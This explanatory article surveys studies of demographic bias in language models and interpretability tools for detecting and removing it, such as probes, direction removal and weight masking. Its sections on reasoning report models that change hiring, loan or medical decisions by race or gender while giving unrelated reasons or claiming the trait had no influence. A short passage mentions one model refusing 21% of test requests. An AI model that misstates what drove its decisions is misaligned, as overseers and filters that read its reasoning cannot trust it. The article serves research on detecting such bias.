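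A model can also serve some people badly by treating everyone identically. Pfohl and colleagues used US census survey data to compare models that were given people's race or ethnicity with models that were not. The information improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, but it helped much less in predicting who earned more than $50,000. The information is useful if people with otherwise identical records tend to have different outcomes depending on their group.

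Few people would object to a chatbot adapting to its users by replying in their language or explaining a term to someone who seems new to a subject.

The objection is that a person's group is often a poor substitute for a fact about that person. Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of women and men as users, and 60% of the women and 40% of the men want a cautious savings plan, while the rest want a riskier one. If the chatbot recommends the cautious plan to everyone, it suits half of the users. If it recommends the cautious plan to women and the riskier plan to men, it suits 60%, but 40% of the women still get a plan that is too cautious for them, and they may never learn that a man would have received different advice.

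A chatbot can avoid this choice by asking how much risk the user is willing to take. Petersen and colleagues describe the same two options for medical models. When the right prediction differs between groups, developers can make separate predictions for each group or collect the missing information that explains the difference. Separate models also have a drawback, since each learns from fewer examples. In Pfohl and colleagues' income data, though, a separate model corrected misleading predictions for one small group, while adding race as an input to a shared model did not.

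A medical model may have to work without the missing measurement because a hormone test takes time and money, but a chatbot can usually ask the user a question easily. This weakens the case for guessing from a name or a dialect, especially when a wrong guess would leave the user with less information. The case for adapting is stronger when the user has stated the trait, the trait changes the right answer, and the chatbot says how it used the trait so the user can correct a mistake.

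## Can looking inside the model reveal a disparity?

Looking inside a model can reveal that it has picked up a person's race or gender, and changing its internal computations can show whether that information affects its decisions. Researchers can inspect the reasoning that some models write out before answering, or the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The written reasoning is unreliable because models often treat groups differently while giving reasons that never mention the group. The internal numbers are more informative, but researchers need access to them and must know which trait to look for.

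### Reasoning that omits race and gender

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model wrote that it was rejecting an applicant for being a man, a filter that read the reasoning could catch the problem at once.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé under two names and told it that only 20 of more than 200 applicants could get an interview. The model accepted the résumé under the name Tamika Williams, reasoning that 20 years of experience and an engineering degree outweighed "some format issues", but rejected it under the name Todd Baker, citing its outdated format and mostly government experience.

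In this test, the model's interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. The researchers examined the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning. Some of these changes were probably random, in which case there was no bias to mention. But random changes go in both directions and tend to cancel out, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

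*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) found similar omissions in seven models that decided on job, loan and university applications. Changing an applicant's apparent race or gender typically moved acceptance rates by 2 to 6 percentage points, in favour of women and minorities. The paper counted a bias as "unverbalized" if the model cited the trait in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants from minority religions, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

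One race-related trait appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, Grok's responses sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and described it as irrelevant. A filter that searched for mentions of race would flag Grok far more often than GPT-4.1, whether or not race had affected the decision.

Shorter explanations have the same problem. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) asked seven mostly small models to choose among five invented doctors and give a brief reason. The models were 2.5 percentage points more likely to choose a doctor with a woman's name than one with a man's name. That advantage would shift about 3% of all choices from men to women, but at most 0.03% of the reasons mentioned gender. Patient ratings had a much larger effect, and 57% to 91% of the reasons mentioned them.

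Asking a model whether gender affected its decision is not a reliable way to find out. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) reports that models often changed their decisions when the genders were swapped, yet labelled gender as having "No Influence".

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a model's explanations help people predict what it will do. But it describes a driving dilemma in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both justified their choice by a "principle of inaction", then chose to swerve when the genders of the people involved were switched.

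A filter that reads the reasoning would miss most of these cases because each explanation is plausible by itself. For example, an outdated résumé format is a legitimate concern, and only the model's response to the paired résumé shows that it excused the same format for someone else.

### Stereotyped processing behind acceptable answers

The length of a model's reasoning can vary with stereotypes even when its final answer is acceptable. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapts a psychological test that measures how quickly people sort words. People usually take longer when the sorting rule conflicts with a stereotype.

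The researchers told five models to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, and counted the reasoning tokens they used before each answer. In their example, a model sorted "Steve" as instructed both times but used 64 tokens under the stereotypical rule and 192 under the reverse. Across ten such tests on various subjects, OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule conflicted with the usual association.

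Three other models usually showed the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on the race and gender tests and refused 21% of all requests. It often identified the psychological test by name, which may have affected its behaviour.

These results are weak evidence of unequal service. All five models also used more tokens when told to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the method detects unfamiliar pairings in general. A longer chain of thought takes more time and costs more money, but the user may still get an equally good answer.

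Associations may still help predict decisions. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that stronger implicit associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical tasks. A developer could use an association test to decide which models need closer testing, but would still have to measure their decisions directly.

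### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. In Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether someone can read a trait, such as gender, from the activations. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect prompts with known identity cues, such as the same request signed with women's and men's names.
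2. Run the prompts through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Find weights that turn each list of activations into a score, positive for one group and negative for the other.
4. Test the probe on prompts with new names and different wording.

The score is

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + c

Here h₁, h₂, … are the activations, and fitting the probe sets the weights w₁, w₂, … and the constant c. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it. The last step needs new names because the probe might otherwise detect only the names it was fitted on.

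A model may have information about a trait even when a probe fails to detect it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an audit in which a gender probe scores 0.70 on a realistic collection of text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a sample of 100 sentences with fewer gender cues, the same probe on the same model scores 0.55, which the auditor could not distinguish from guessing.

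A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the trait. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) found information about the gender of sign-off names inside a small Llama model, but adding such names had no consistent effect on responses to workplace writing requests. The style of the request mattered more. When GPT-4 rewrote requests to include features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", models tended to produce plainer, less formal documents. Some users may prefer such documents, so this difference in style is not necessarily worse service.

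*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports a similar result for opinion surveys. Differences between groups in Mistral-7B's internal representations partly matched differences in how real Americans answered. But when Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, the model's predicted answers changed by less than 2% of their error. To find out whether a model uses a trait, researchers have to change the model's internal information about that trait and see whether the output changes.

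### Removing a direction

Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender. They found each direction by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's, instead of training a probe. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v is the original activation, v′ is the edited one, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint. The dot product v·u is the original activation's position along the direction.

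Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 4) for one group and (0, 0) for the other. The direction is then (0.6, 0.8), the groups' average positions along it are 5 and 0, and the midpoint is 2.5. An applicant with activation (4, 2) has position 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, which is 1.5 past the midpoint. Subtracting 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.1, 0.8), which has position 2.5. After the edit, every applicant has position 2.5 along this direction, and the rest of the activation is unchanged.

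The researchers tested this on hiring decisions. They used 111 real résumés from people in information technology, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The model had to decide whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and they averaged the results across the warnings.

With simple prompts, the racial gap was at most about 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of Meta's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. With the same details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

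Whenever such gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's statements about diversity might have caused the gaps, but those in the three commercial models remained about as large when the researchers deleted the statements. In a later hiring test, Morla and colleagues also found that White men's names scored lowest, though by a much smaller margin.

After the edit, the gaps in the open-weight models were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, so the edit was not fitted to these résumés. The edit also reduced the racial gap when résumés had no names and suggested race only through a college affiliation, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. This is good evidence that the models had been using racial information in their decisions.

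The edit had side effects, which the table shows for a general-knowledge test and for the share of candidates accepted with realistic prompts:

| Model | Knowledge score before | Knowledge score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
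| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. However, closing a gap does not require changing the overall acceptance rate, and Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points. The edit seems to have made that model more lenient overall, so an employer would need to check the quality of its decisions as well as the gap.

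An edit can also reduce one disparity with little effect on another. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing a gender direction from Mistral-7B reduced a measure of gender-related recommendations by 0.169, while the same measure for race changed by only 0.004. In Qwen3-8B, removing a direction was up to 9.2 times as effective as telling the model to ignore demographics.

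Other internal changes have been less successful. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) identified the neurons that responded most to cues about race and ethnicity and reversed the sign of their activations, but the biased behaviour persisted. The study found that demographic information was spread widely through the models, so changing only those neurons may leave much of it in place.

### Finding the weights behind a gap

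Researchers can also look for a disparity in the model's weights, which stay fixed while the activations change with each prompt. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this with BERT, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to detect dementia from speech transcripts.

Researchers trained one copy of a model to detect dementia and another to predict the speaker's gender, then recorded which weights changed most in each. Weights that changed a lot in both copies were likely to connect gender with the diagnosis, so the researchers set them to zero in the dementia model.

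In one test, the rate at which the model wrongly flagged healthy people as having dementia differed by 22 percentage points between women and men. Removing 10% of the model's weights reduced the difference to 3 points, while a measure of how well it detected dementia fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

The method is promising, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The dataset covered only 290 people and included many repeated transcripts. The researchers also made the test deliberately hard, with mostly men among the dementia cases in the training data and mostly women among those in the test data. By the proportions they describe, a test set of 150 transcripts would include only 12 or 13 from healthy women, so a single false alarm would change the women's false-alarm rate by about 8 percentage points.

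### When these methods can be used

Editing activations or weights requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks could measure the gaps in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but apply their edit only to open-weight models. An outside auditor of a commercial chatbot would need the developer's cooperation to make such an edit.

The researcher also has to choose the trait in advance. Karvonen and Marks looked for race (Black or White) and gender (male or female), so their edit was not designed to correct a bias about age or disability. Arcuschin and colleagues widened the search by having a language model read 30 sample applications for each task and suggest traits that might matter. They then tested those traits with paired applications, which required no access to the model's internals. They found, for example, that Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.8 percentage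 points higher when the applicant seemed proficient in English. This approach can still miss traits that the language model does not suggest.

Looking inside a model might eventually reveal a risk before it affects decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined models that seemed fair when given simple prompts, and found hints that models with more internal features related to race or gender became more biased when given realistic prompts. They tested too few models to draw a firm conclusion. They also tried to predict which warnings against bias would fail, but got inconsistent results.

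Removing a direction is most useful when a model can do a task equally well for everyone but reacts to an identity cue. It is unlikely to help when the model lacks knowledge or skill. If a model leaves a deadline out of its voting advice in Spanish because it learned too little from Spanish text, removing information about the user's identity from its later layers will not supply that deadline.
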